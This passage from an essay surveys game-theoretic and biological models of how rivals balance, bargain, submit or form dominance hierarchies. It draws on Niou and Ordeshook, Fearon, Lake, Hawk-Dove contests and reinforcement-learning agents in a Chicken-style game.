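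In the model, the strongest agent can also lose everything. If a fourth agent with a power of 10 joins the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the other three remove it. They have a combined power of 12 and can trust one another for the reasons just given. None of them could trust the newcomer as a partner, because it would outweigh any one or two of them. If its power were 13, it would rule all of them.

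Making agents harder to subdue helps the weak less clearly here than it does with two rivals. Suppose that a coalition needs at least 60 percent of the power to remove the others, perhaps because defense is easier than attack. In (3, 4, 5), the agents with 4 and 5 have 75 percent between them, so they can remove the agent with 3. Afterwards the stronger partner has only 56 percent, too little to remove the weaker. The two can therefore trust each other, and the weakest agent loses the protection that their mutual fear would have given it at a lower threshold.

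The table compares the two models for a total of 300 units, using the simple majority rule in both.

| Powers | Niou and Ordeshook | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| (120, 100, 80) | All three survive | All three survive |
| (100, 100, 100) | All three survive | Two remove the third |
| (160, 80, 60) | The strongest can take over the rest | The strongest rules alone |
| (145, 145, 10) | All three survive | The two equals remove the smallest |
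| (100, 100, 90, 10) | The smallest is dispensable | The two equals remove both others |
| (101, 100, 89, 10) | The smallest is dispensable | The 89 goes and the smallest survives |

The models agree when one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and when there are three unequal agents and none is that strong. They disagree about equals mainly because a threatened state in Niou and Ordeshook's model can save itself by transferring resources, while the targets of a purge have nothing to offer. In the last row, the two strongest agents keep the smallest as a counterweight. Without it, the agent with 101 would remove the one with 100. They keep it rather than the agent with 89 because a smaller partner takes less of the spoils.

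I doubt that the fate of a real state or politician would depend on a single unit of power in 300. The agents in both models know everyone's power exactly, but Defense Priorities (2024) points out that no single measure of power applies equally well to all states. A ruler who can't tell a partner with 100 units from one with 101 can't know whether a purge is safe. I expect this uncertainty would make agents more cautious about small coalitions, but it could also tempt an overconfident agent to strike.

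### Leaving the work to others

So far, we have assumed that every agent joins a coalition if it would benefit from the coalition's existence. This assumption is often the weakest step in the argument. Stopping a would-be hegemon protects everyone it threatens, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to free ride. Güner, in *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems*, describes related difficulties that earlier writers raised. Allies have to agree on how to share the costs, and each may worry that a partner who gains more from the alliance will become a threat later.

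Free riding is most tempting when a coalition has more members than it needs. If a leader has 120 units of strength and six smaller states have 30 each, any five of them outweigh the leader by 150 to 120, so the sixth can stay out and get the same protection. If two stay out, the remaining four only match the leader. Nobody resisting is also an equilibrium, because a state that resisted alone would be outmatched four to one. With only three agents, neither of the two weaker ones can stop the leader without the other, so the coalition has no spare member.

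Buck-passing is a form of free riding in which a threatened agent leaves a particular rival to do the fighting. In (120, 100, 80), the weakest state might stand aside while the other two fight. If a long war destroyed 50 units on each side, they would have 70 and 50 left, making the bystander the strongest of the three. If the leader won quickly, it would have 220, and the bystander would be its next victim. Buck-passing therefore relies on the war being long and destructive, so the expectation of heavy losses that makes conquest unattractive to the leader also encourages its rivals to pass the buck.

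Distrust among allies can reduce free riding. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler model partners who face a common enemy but also fear each other. The partners' rivalry makes them commit more resources in advance, which raises their chance of winning. The weaker partner has to commit a larger share of its resources than the stronger one. This reverses a classic result by the economist Mancur Olson, in which small members of an alliance leave a disproportionate burden to the large ones.

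Horowitz lists other ways balancing can fail, including uneven economic growth. Potential defenders may dislike conflict so much that they let a victim fall. An aggressor who enjoys risk may attack without knowing whether anyone will respond. Offensive weapons can presumably decide a war before allies arrive. Alliances can also be rigid, for technological or political reasons, which keeps the states that ought to combine from doing so.

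This last failure bears on heterogeneity. Waltz's theory assumes that states will ally with whoever is useful, whatever they think of one another. But if two threatened agents regard each other as illegitimate, or can't coordinate their forces, their differences help the hegemon. To argue that heterogeneity prevents hierarchy, one has to show that it hinders the would-be ruler more than it hinders the resistance.

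### Joining the strongest

Threatened agents can also side with the leader. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, notes that scholars have traditionally held that states balance against threatening increases in power, while practitioners through the ages have expected states to bandwagon, or join the rising power. A great power that expects others to join a rising rival has reason to defend remote places of little value in themselves.

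Waltz warns against bandwagoning because the leader may later turn on its helpers, which is also how the weaker partner reasons in (3, 4, 5). This reasoning is sound if the agent can count on others to resist too. But suppose the powers are (140, 90, 70), and the leader invites the middle agent to help it divide up the weakest. If the leader takes more than 10 of the 70 units, it will have more than half of the total, so the middle agent should refuse. However, the leader can make a similar offer to the weakest agent, and if the middle agent expects the weakest to accept, refusing only means that it will be attacked first.

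Wang (2025) models a superpower facing two weaker parties that are culturally close to each other and alien to it. The superpower can fight both or ally with one against the other. An ally makes it stronger and better able to keep what it has, but leaves it with fewer nations and less wealth to rob. A leader interested in plunder may therefore refuse an ally that would make victory more certain, and so drive the two weaker parties together.

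Bandwagoning can also be worthwhile when nobody expects a war. In Güner's account, states that align with a superpower get protection, technology and aid, but lose some freedom of action and may have to share the burden of its interventions. The game is evolutionary, so states gradually copy whichever policy seems to increase resources rather than working out the best one in advance. States that do not align build up their own strength, because the model assumes they cannot form an alliance against the superpower.

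In Güner's model, the states may all balance against the superpower, all bandwagon with it, or divide, depending on the conditions. Some may even align with a threatening superpower or balance against a benign one. Only states that differ, for example in their past relations with the superpower, can end up on opposite sides. This suggests that heterogeneity can split the resistance even when everyone would be safer united. However, the model is a weak basis for predictions, and Güner says one can only speculate about whether its conclusions are meaningful.

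Morelli and Park (2014), in *Internal Hierarchy and Stable Coalition Structures*, study agents of different abilities who must choose between a low rank in a strong organization and a higher rank in a weaker one. They prove that the more unequally organizations divide their gains among the ranks, the more rival organizations a stable system contains. A leader who keeps most of the gains therefore gives able followers a reason to leave and form their own organization. Morelli and Park have political parties, firms and gangs in mind more than countries, and their agents can leave as a group, which makes exit easier than it would be for a single subject.

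### When the leader is too far ahead

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, no coalition can defeat a leader with more than half of all resources. In practice, the leader may need less. If free riding and poor coordination leave a coalition with only 70 percent of its members' combined strength, the two weaker states in (120, 100, 80) have an effective strength of 126, barely more than the leader's 120. A leader with 124 of the 300 units, or 41 percent, would be stronger than a coalition of the other two.

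The United States after the Cold War is the main example of such a lead. Many scholars expected it to be brief because such concentrated power would frighten other states into restoring the balance. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity, a system with one superpower, was durable and peaceful. In Wohlforth's view, the American lead was so large that no state was likely to be able to challenge it in any basic element of power for decades. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would fail to stay involved in the world. As *Unrest Assured* summarizes the argument, such a lead ends the rivalry for first place and gives the leader an incentive to manage security globally.

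If Wohlforth is right, a growing lead at first gives the others more reason to combine against the leader, but past some point it makes combining pointless. A would-be hegemon is therefore in the most danger when it is strong enough to alarm the others but not yet strong enough to defeat them together, like the agent with a power of 10 in the earlier example.

More than two decades later, *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) maintained that balancing, which had shaped relations among the great powers from the start of the modern state system through the Cold War, was still largely absent because other countries could not match American power by joining alliances. A reply published by the Cato Institute objects to how the paper counts poles, or leading powers. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles, although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its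 time. By that definition, a system can have several poles even if one of them could defeat any other. The dispute is partly about what "pole" means, and the coalition models suggest it is more useful to ask whether the other states could outweigh the leader if they combined.

The absence of an alliance against the leader has other possible explanations. Güner reviews the theory that states balance against threats, not against power as such. On this view, a distant superpower with defensive forces and no aggressive plans may attract allies. Any superpower is far from some states, and they may want its help against a neighboring rival. Others have argued that weaker states practice "soft balancing", using nonmilitary means to delay and frustrate the leader's policies. Critics call this ordinary diplomatic friction. Layne adds that states may arm to gain freedom of action from the leader without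 trying to match it.

It is hard to choose among these explanations from one case. Jervis (2009), in *Unipolarity*, concedes that there is "neither a powerful theory nor much evidence" about how unipolar systems work. Wagner (2004), in *Bargaining, War, and Alliances*, gives a reason to expect less balancing than the older models predict. When three states can bargain over what they want as well as fight for it, they balance, if at all, to reduce the risk from possible future shifts in military strength.

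Even a leader that no coalition can stop does not automatically rule the others. In the models of Niou and Ordeshook and of Acemoglu and colleagues, the winner uses up no resources in winning or in keeping what it has won. If ruling other states took a lot of resources, the leader could still leave the weaker states alone, which would be hegemony without hierarchy. This could also save the state with 10 units in (100, 100, 90, 10), although no other state needs it as an ally.

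## When a rival accepts another's authority by agreement

A leader that would be worse off after conquering its rivals may still rule some of them if they agree to obey it. Many small states have let a stronger one station troops on their soil or have adopted its currency, and the thirteen American states gave up much of their independence after 1787 without fighting one another. Song expects the losses from conflict to keep rivals independent, but wanting to avoid those losses can also lead rivals to accept another's authority.

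### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

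More generally, count the whole stake as 1. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be what a war would cost A and B. A expects p − c₁ from war and B expects 1 − p − c₂. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war if A's share lies between

p − c₁ and p + c₂.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c₁ + c₂, so it exists whenever war has any cost and widens as that cost rises. The table shows the range for a stake of 100 when A would win with probability 0.7. The last column assumes that each side now holds 50.

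| Cost of war to each side | A's share in the bargaining range | Would A gain by attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 to 75 | Yes |
| 20 | 50 to 90 | A breaks even |
| 30 | 40 to 100 | No |

When war costs each side 30, B would do no worse by surrendering everything than by fighting. Negotiated submission is therefore still possible when war costs are high, and B will accept even harsher terms if war is the only alternative. But high costs also weaken A's threat to fight. A expects 40 from a war and already has 50, so B can refuse to give up anything. B will then submit only if it gets something in return, such as protection from a third party or relief from the expense of arming.

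That relief can be large. In the earlier example from Hirshleifer's model, each of two heavily armed rivals had an income of only 17, while a single authority would have left 80 to share. If A were that authority, it could give B anything between 17 and 63, and both would be better off. The cost of remaining independent is a reason to accept a ruler in this example, but it can also be a reason for war, as Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem*. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to attack or into some form of dictatorship.

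Fearon's result assumes that the sides can divide the stake, and supreme authority looks hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of letting the candidates alternate. Powell replies that the rivals could still draw lots. If a throne is worth 100, each side is equally likely to win a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the throne's value, then each side expects 40 from fighting and 50 from a coin toss. But the loser of the toss still has an army and can expect 40 from using it. Rivals can therefore agree on who takes an indivisible throne, but they need some way to make the loser accept the result.

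The rivals may also disagree about who would win. If both sides in Fearon's $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division can satisfy both. They can't resolve the disagreement by talking, because each gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. Fearon suggests that a small nation, such as the Finns or the Chechens, may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. In that case, a would-be ruler that doesn't know how hard a rival would be to subdue or rule can end up in a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

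### Why the terms may not hold

In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more concessions. The Winter War followed, although Fearon thinks both sides clearly wanted to avoid it. Finland might have preferred to give up the islands rather than fight if Stalin could have committed to demanding nothing more.

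Fearon and Powell both analyze concessions that weaken the side making them. A rival that gives up its arms in exchange for a promise of good treatment is an extreme case. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income. B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 a year from fighting now. Once B has disarmed, A would be certain to win a war and get 80 a year, so it would gain by breaking any promise that left it with less. B can therefore count on at most 20 a year. Even if A gave B the entire income in the first year, within seven years B would have received less in total than it could have expected from fighting at the start.

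Powell finds that such bargaining breaks down when the shift in one side's chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the income that war destroys, provided that both sides care enough about the future. Here disarmament shifts that chance by 0.4, which exceeds the threshold of 0.25. A more destructive war would again make submission more acceptable. If war destroyed three tenths of the income instead, the threshold would be 0.43. B could then expect 28 from fighting, while A could credibly promise 30, so B would rather disarm than fight.

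But B may have a third choice. If it now receives 40 of the 100 and attacking would leave A worse off, B can turn down the 30 and stay as it is. Both sides then remain armed, independent and at peace. In this example, A is deterred from attacking by the losses it would suffer in a war, while B rejects A's rule because A can't promise to treat it well afterwards.

Submission may succeed in small steps when a single large step would fail. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which one state repeatedly demands territory from another, and each loss of territory makes the loser weaker. If power shifts smoothly as land changes hands, there is no war, because the stronger state always asks for just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between yielding and fighting, and the weaker one keeps yielding. War can break out if one concession shifts the odds sharply, for example when it includes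 a mountain pass. If Finland's islands were such a concession, they were more important than their small area would suggest.

Submission can also be good for a state but bad for the people who run it. Powell models this with two factions. Suppose a settlement would leave their state with 60, while a war would give it a 0.6 chance of having 80 and otherwise nothing, an average of 48. The faction in office takes 80 percent of whatever the state has, and the other faction gets the rest. If the faction now in office has a 30 percent chance of staying there after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory, it can expect about 23 from the settlement and 36 from the war, so it will choose war even though the state would do better by settling. A would-be ruler could presumably reduce this resistance by guaranteeing the local leaders their positions, which may cost much less than compensating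 the whole country.

### Lake's contracts between states

Submission can be partial. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, measures hierarchy by how many of a subordinate's actions the dominant state may legitimately regulate. A subordinate may accept the dominant state's right to forbid it outside alliances, but not to order it into a war. A subordinate that gives up only some decisions and keeps most of its army has less to fear if the dominant state breaks its promises.

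Lake treats such relations as contracts in which states pool their efforts because they can produce security more cheaply together. Much of the saving comes from scale. A dominant state has to pay for ships, aircraft and bases before it can protect anyone in a distant region, but it can then protect a second state for much less. If the initial cost is 50 and each protected state adds 5, protecting one state costs 55, while protecting ten costs 10 each. With more states to protect, the dominant state can ask each subordinate to give up less of its sovereignty in return for the same protection.

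Pooling also exposes each partner to opportunism, since an ally may leave the work to others, desert in a crisis or drag its partners into a war. The table uses invented numbers to show how a state might weigh this danger against the cost of governing.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of opportunism | Cost of governing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Protectorate | 8 | 6 | 14 |
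| Empire | 2 | 20 | 22 |

If pooling saves 16, only the protectorate is worth having. If the partner is reliable enough to reduce the alliance's losses from opportunism to 5, the alliance becomes the best choice, so trustworthy rivals need less hierarchy to cooperate. Lake illustrated the theory with the early Cold War, when the United States led an alliance in Western Europe while the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe much more like an empire.

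Even the American alliance contained some hierarchy. By occupying and protecting West Germany, the United States also made Germany's neighbors safer, and American leaders feared that these countries would benefit without contributing. According to Lake, the United States therefore required its allies to contribute to the common defense, and it obtained military bases and operating rights in return for aid. An American officer has always held the alliance's supreme command in Europe.

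To test the theory, Lake measured other countries' subordination to the United States between 1950 and 2000. The index of security hierarchy rises with the number of American troops per resident of a country and falls with the number of its allies that are not also American allies. The index of economic hierarchy rises with how closely a country ties its currency to the dollar and how much it depends on trade with the United States rather than with other major powers. Each index equals 1 for the highest-scoring country in 1995, which was Panama for security and Canada for economics.

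In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) used these indices to study defense spending as a share of national output. *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, reruns the analysis on Lake's data with a different statistical model. Among countries with similar incomes, political systems and military capabilities, a 0.1 rise in security hierarchy goes with about 14 percent lower defense spending. Economic hierarchy has no clear relationship with defense spending. This suggests that states spend less on arms when they depend on American troops and alliances, but not when they depend only on American markets.

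Other findings fit the idea of an exchange. Lake reports that the United States is more likely to help its subordinates in a crisis, and that they are more likely to join its wars, though many contribute little or nothing to the fighting. The course notes also report that countries with more security hierarchy are less likely to start military disputes.

But countries subordinate to the United States cluster in a few regions, especially the Americas and Western Europe. When Lake controls for region, the effects of hierarchy are typically no longer statistically significant. Lake attributes this to the difficulty of separating the effect of a country's own subordination from the effect of its neighbors' subordination. However, a country in a quiet region might spend little on defense whether or not it had a protector. The index also leaves out informal alliances with the United States, such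 as those of Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which have all long spent heavily on defense. Counting these countries as more subordinate would probably weaken the result. The evidence makes it plausible that subordination saves money, but the size of the saving is very uncertain.

Lake also finds that regions with more American hierarchy tend to be more peaceful. Argentina and Brazil have managed their rivalry better than India and Pakistan, which Lake attributes partly to American authority in South America. Southeast Asia is an exception. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations developed into a security organization after the United States withdrew from Vietnam, so its members did not need an American ruler to cooperate.

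### Followers who choose a leader

People in small groups also accept leaders without being conquered. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) models when self-interested people would do this. Each group member can give up 1 unit of payoff to contribute to a common project. Each contribution produces 2 units, which all the members share equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only 0.5 units from its own contribution, so everyone would rather leave the work to others.

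Members of a group can watch one another and punish those who don't contribute. But in a group of 20, this takes 380 acts of watching each round, because each member has to watch 19 others. A leader from outside the group could watch everyone with only 20. Members are also tempted to leave the watching and punishing to others, so cooperation without a leader breaks down as the group grows. Paying a leader to enforce contributions can then make everyone better off.

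How much the leader takes depends on competition for the job. If watching one member costs 0.05, a leader breaks even by taking 2.5 percent of the output. The followers gain as long as the leader takes less than 50 percent, since the group would otherwise produce nothing. When several equally able candidates compete, the leader's share falls until leader and followers earn the same. With 20 followers, that share is just under 5 percent, and everyone earns about 0.9 per round. A leader without competitors could take close to 50 percent, earning nearly 19 and leaving the followers almost nothing. If replacing the leader is costly for followers, the leader can take any extra amount smaller than that cost.

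Leaving can also become harder over time. In Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann's model, from *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism* (2014), people in small groups first accept leaders who help organize production, for example by coordinating the building of an irrigation system. The surplus allows the groups to grow until people can no longer live in the same area without a leader. If moving elsewhere is also difficult, leaders can take much more without losing their followers, so a hierarchy that began by consent can last after the followers have lost their alternatives.

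Another reason to accept leaders is that they can speed up decisions. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, simulated groups of up to 1,000 people who talk until their opinions nearly agree. Larger groups take longer, but the time grows more slowly with group size if a few members are more persuasive, stubborn and talkative than the rest. These leaders help even though they are no better informed than anyone else. In these simulations, the time saved can be enough for hierarchy to evolve, even if leaders use their influence to get a larger share of resources.

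Differences in influence therefore favor hierarchy in this model. But if several leaders are very influential, each is slow to be convinced, and they can win followers from one another and delay agreement. That is closer to Song's situation, in which every rival is capable and none readily defers.

Some evidence from small societies supports the idea that people accept leaders when a task takes many people. Hooper and colleagues compare two groups of Inuit whalers. In northern Alaska, crews of seven to ten men hunted bowhead whales weighing around 10,000 kilograms under a formal chief, who also managed the sharing of the meat. The Mackenzie Inuit hunted much smaller beluga whales from one-man kayaks, kept whatever they harpooned and had much weaker leadership. In war, 81 percent of the foraging societies in a standard sample had a formal or informal leader. But Hooper and colleagues acknowledge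 that leaders may also use a conflict to assert dominance, so these patterns don't prove that followers consented.

A handful of great powers need a supervisor less than a large group does. If each member monitors every other, five states have 20 monitoring tasks between them, while a group of 20 has 380. States also can't move their territory away from a bad ruler. But a small state may be able to choose among several protectors, and competition among them should limit what each can demand. If so, having several strong rivals would make partial submission more attractive to weak states and make it less likely that one ruler comes to rule everyone.

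### Rulers who bind themselves

A would-be ruler can also reduce what a rival loses by submitting if it makes it harder for itself to exploit its subjects later. In the earlier example, A could promise a disarmed B only 20 a year because force would bring A 80. Suppose A would lose another 20 a year in trade and allies' support if it broke the agreement. Force would then bring A only 60, so it could credibly promise B 40. B had that much when it was independent, so even a small gain from protection would make submission worthwhile. A gives up the chance to take more later in exchange for an agreement that B would otherwise refuse.

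John Ikenberry develops this argument in *After Victory* (2001), which studies the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that emerges from such a war with a large lead can take as much as possible, or it can offer weaker states rules and institutions that limit what it may do. Ikenberry argues that the leader may choose restraint because its lead will not last forever and because willing partners are easier to manage than resentful ones. Weaker states gain a voice in the leader's decisions and some protection against domination or abandonment. He finds this bargain most fully developed in the alliances and economic institutions the United States built after 1945. He thinks democracies can make such commitments more credibly because their decisions are more open and harder to reverse.

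But the penalty has to come from someone the leader does not control. If A can dismiss the judges, replace the allies and ignore the institutions without much consequence, its promise is no more credible than before. The American record after 1945 is mixed. The security alliance in Europe lasted, but by 1975 the United States had abandoned the fixed exchange rate system it had led, largely for domestic political and economic reasons. Lake finds that American economic authority over Western Europe disappeared at about the same time. The institutions did not stop the United States from changing the terms, but it also lost much of the authority those terms had supported.

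A strong state sometimes limits its power more directly. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Giving up power reassures rivals better than a promise does, but a state that gives up enough to be harmless may become too weak to rule.

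### Unions without a ruling member

Rivals can also set up an authority that belongs to none of them. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker described federal union as a bargain between politicians. Those who propose it want to extend the territory they control but cannot or will not do so by conquest. Those who accept it give up some independence because they want help against an outside military or diplomatic threat, or a share in some opportunity abroad. The difficulty of subduing other states is therefore one reason to offer them a union, which is nearly the opposite of the role this difficulty has in Song's claim.

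Voluntary unions are rare, however. Joseph Parent, in *Uniting States* (2011), treats them as an unusually strong and lasting form of balancing. States usually give up less independence in an alliance and can leave it more easily, so they unite only when they share a threat that is serious, likely to last and similarly dangerous to all of them. Even then, leaders must overcome opposition at home. Gran Colombia, which united much of northern South America in 1819, had broken up by 1831.

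The American states had first tried a looser arrangement. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax, and all thirteen states had to approve any amendment. The Constitution drafted in 1787 gave Congress the power to tax and to raise an army. It would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and would bind only states that ratified, so one or two states could not block the rest.

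The Constitution also limited what the new government and the larger states could do to the smaller ones. It gave each state two senators, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The states had to give up most of their independent military powers but kept their militias. In *Federalist* No. 46, James Madison estimated that the federal government could maintain an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that it would face nearly half a million militiamen. If Madison was right, the states could accept a common authority and still be able to resist it, which made that authority's promises easier to believe.

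The states consented under some pressure. Rhode Island ratified the Constitution only in May 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. A state that might have preferred to keep the Articles of Confederation had to choose between joining the new union and facing it alone.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who has studied the early American union as an alternative to the European state system, calls an order of this kind a "negarchy". He presents it as a third form of order, alongside anarchy and hierarchy, in which members use divided powers to restrain one another and their common government. In the early United States, the federal government could make binding decisions, so the states no longer lived in anarchy, but Virginia did not rule Delaware. Capable rivals can thus accept a common government without being ruled by one of their number.

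The states in the early union did not agree on whether a state could leave. Eleven tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government brought them back by force in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Federal authority over those states, which their predecessors had accepted by agreement, now rested on conquest.

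## Differences in strength and skill

In Fearon's account, rivals may fight because they disagree about who would win. An obvious difference in strength removes that disagreement, so unequal rivals may settle on a ranking more easily than equal ones. Biologists have studied this in animals for half a century, often with the Hawk-Dove game.

Two animals want the same food, worth 10 to either. Each can play hawk and fight for it, or play dove, which means displaying but retreating if the other attacks. When two equally strong hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the food or suffering a serious injury, which counts as a loss of 30, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. Two doves get 5 each on average, and a hawk takes all the food from a dove. If nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable outcome is for each to play hawk a third of the time. One meeting in nine then ends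 in a fight, and each animal gets 3.3 on average.

If both animals can see that one of them would win nine fights out of ten, the weaker expects −26 from fighting, so it withdraws and gets nothing, while the stronger gets 10 without a fight. Their combined payoff is 10, compared with 6.7 for two equals, but the stronger gets all of it, and the weaker would have done better against an equal.

Biologists call the resulting order a dominance hierarchy. It is much looser than a hierarchy in which one agent's decisions bind the others, because a subordinate hen gives up food or a perch but doesn't take orders. Evidence from animals therefore bears on whether rivals can form a ranking without constant fighting, but forming a ranking is only one step toward having a ruler.

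In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) review how animals assess which of them would win a fight. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers mainly when these displays have not revealed a clear difference. The most damaging contests tend to be between animals of similar strength. However, a visible difference doesn't prevent a fight if the weaker side would lose everything by yielding. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. A rival that expects its opponent to destroy it if it yields has a similar reason to fight, even when it is likely to lose.

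In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) simulated thousands of groups of eight animals that learned from their fights and had only rough information about one another's strength. Stable rankings formed, stronger animals tended to rank higher, and almost all pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. When low-ranking animals could still reproduce without winning contests, and so lost less by submitting, evolution favored animals that gave up more readily after a defeat.

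Contests are sometimes settled by who got there first. If intruders always yield to owners, every owner keeps its territory and no animal needs to rank above another. In an early experiment with speckled wood butterflies, a male that had just occupied a sunny spot always beat the previous owner, which seemed to confirm such a convention. But in later field observations, returning owners usually won their spots back. Leimar and McNamara think owners generally win because they are stronger or value the territory more, so possession alone may not protect a weak owner.

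### How a small lead can grow

Rivals that start out equal may become unequal as they fight. In many species, an animal that has won a fight is more likely to win its next one, even against a new opponent, and a loser is more likely to lose again. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* lists evidence for them in animals from insects to humans, and attributes them to changes in hormones or in how an animal perceives its own ability.

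The effects of strength and skill are easier to see in pairs than in groups. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, describe an experiment in which pairs of cichlid fish met, spent two weeks apart, long enough to forget each other, and met again. The same fish dominated both times in 94 percent of isolated pairs, but in only 75 percent of pairs within groups of four. Most of the groups formed a different ranking the second time. In another experiment, fish that had lost an earlier fight lost 87 percent of their contests in isolated pairs but only 59 percent in groups of four, which is not clearly different from chance. A ranking usually formed in groups, but neither strength nor past defeats reliably predicted which fish would dominate.

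Eric Bonabeau, who studies complex systems, and colleagues proposed a model in 1995 in which a ranking can grow from complete equality. Agents wander over a grid and fight when they meet. Each has a status score that starts at zero. The winner of a fight gains one point, and the loser loses F points, where F is at least 1. After every round, all scores shrink toward zero by a fraction μ, as memories of past fights fade. An agent's chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference formula, with status in place of effort and η in place of k, so a larger η makes a lead in status matter more. Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, calculate when two agents will remain equal on average. If ρ is the probability of a fight in each round, equality is stable as long as

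ρ < 2μ / (η(1 − μ)(1 + F)).

With μ = 0.1, η = 1 and F = 1, the threshold for ρ is 0.11. Suppose one agent gains a 0.1-point lead by luck, which gives it a 52.5 percent chance of winning the next fight. If ρ is 0.05, its lead shrinks by about 5 percent a round. If ρ is 0.2, the lead grows by 8 percent a round at first and levels off at about 3.4 points, where the leader wins 97 percent of fights. Faster forgetting raises the threshold, and a greater penalty for losing lowers it.

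Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada (2020), in *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation*, found that groups of 32 agents in a simplified model could settle into two or three levels, depending partly on slight differences in initial status. Once a ranking exists, ability may matter less. *Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies* (2018) considers how much more talented a challenger must be to overcome the advantage of an opponent's higher rank. If the required margin is large, agents rise only when someone above them leaves.

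These results depend on the model's exact rules. In a later version by the physicist Dietrich Stauffer, status matters more as the group becomes more unequal. Lacasa and Luque show that equality is stable in this version however often the agents fight, but that a ranking can also be stable if fights are frequent enough. In that case, a group that starts equal would stay equal, while one that starts with large enough differences would keep a ranking.

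The Bonabeau model suggests a limit to Song's claim, since comparable capability may protect rivals only if they seldom fight or if winning brings little lasting advantage. Great powers fight less often than hens, but the advantage from winning land or industry may last much longer than a fish's memory of a fight.

### Rankings among learning agents

An early experiment with AI agents also produced rankings without any initial difference in strength. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In each round of the game, "Chicken Coop", agents met in random pairs and chose to press or yield. If one pressed and the other yielded, the first got 5 and the second got −2. Each got 0 if both yielded and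 −10 if both pressed. The agents knew nothing about an opponent except its identity.

The 300 groups settled on 248 different rankings, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If a coin toss had decided each pair's relationship, only about 2 percent of six-agent groups would have been free of cycles. Each group's ranking was arbitrary, but once it had formed, no subordinate could gain by challenging it, because a subordinate that pressed against an agent that also pressed would lose 10 instead of 2.

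The agents needed to tell one another apart. When Rachum and colleagues added noise to the information about opponents' identities, dominance relationships became weaker. Rankings could also persist after most of the agents were replaced. After two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically reproduced about 80 percent of the relationships among the agents they replaced. In preliminary runs with faster learning, however, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

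The agents in this experiment could not leave, form alliances or trade, so the results are weak evidence about whether a ruler would emerge among more capable agents. The results do show that rivals with equal strength and identical aims can settle into unequal roles simply because they would lose so much by fighting. Song expects high losses from fighting to keep rivals independent, but here they kept some agents subordinate.

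### Differences that keep arising

*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) tests whether it matters when differences among agents arise. Each simulated agent has a capability score, and the initial scores average about 100. One setting, c, controls how widely these initial scores vary. Another, u, controls the size of random mutations in the scores of offspring.

The agents look for food in groups of three, where one becomes the speaker and the other two listen. More capable agents are more likely to speak and receive more of the food, and capability also affects how many offspring agents have. A child's capability score comes mostly from its stronger parent. If the parents score 102 and 98, the child starts at 101.8, and a mutation may then raise or lower its score.

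Mao and Tino recorded who listened to whom and measured how closely this network resembled a set of layers. Their measure, trophic incoherence, comes from the study of food webs. It gives every agent a level, h, and checks whether listeners are exactly one level below their speakers. If agent i listened to agent j on wᵢⱼ occasions, the measure is

Σ wᵢⱼ(hⱼ − hᵢ − 1)² / Σ wᵢⱼ,

using the levels that fit the network best. If A listens only to B and B only to C, the levels 0, 1 and 2 fit perfectly and the result is 0. If C also listens to A equally often, influence runs in a circle, all three have the same level, and the result is 1.

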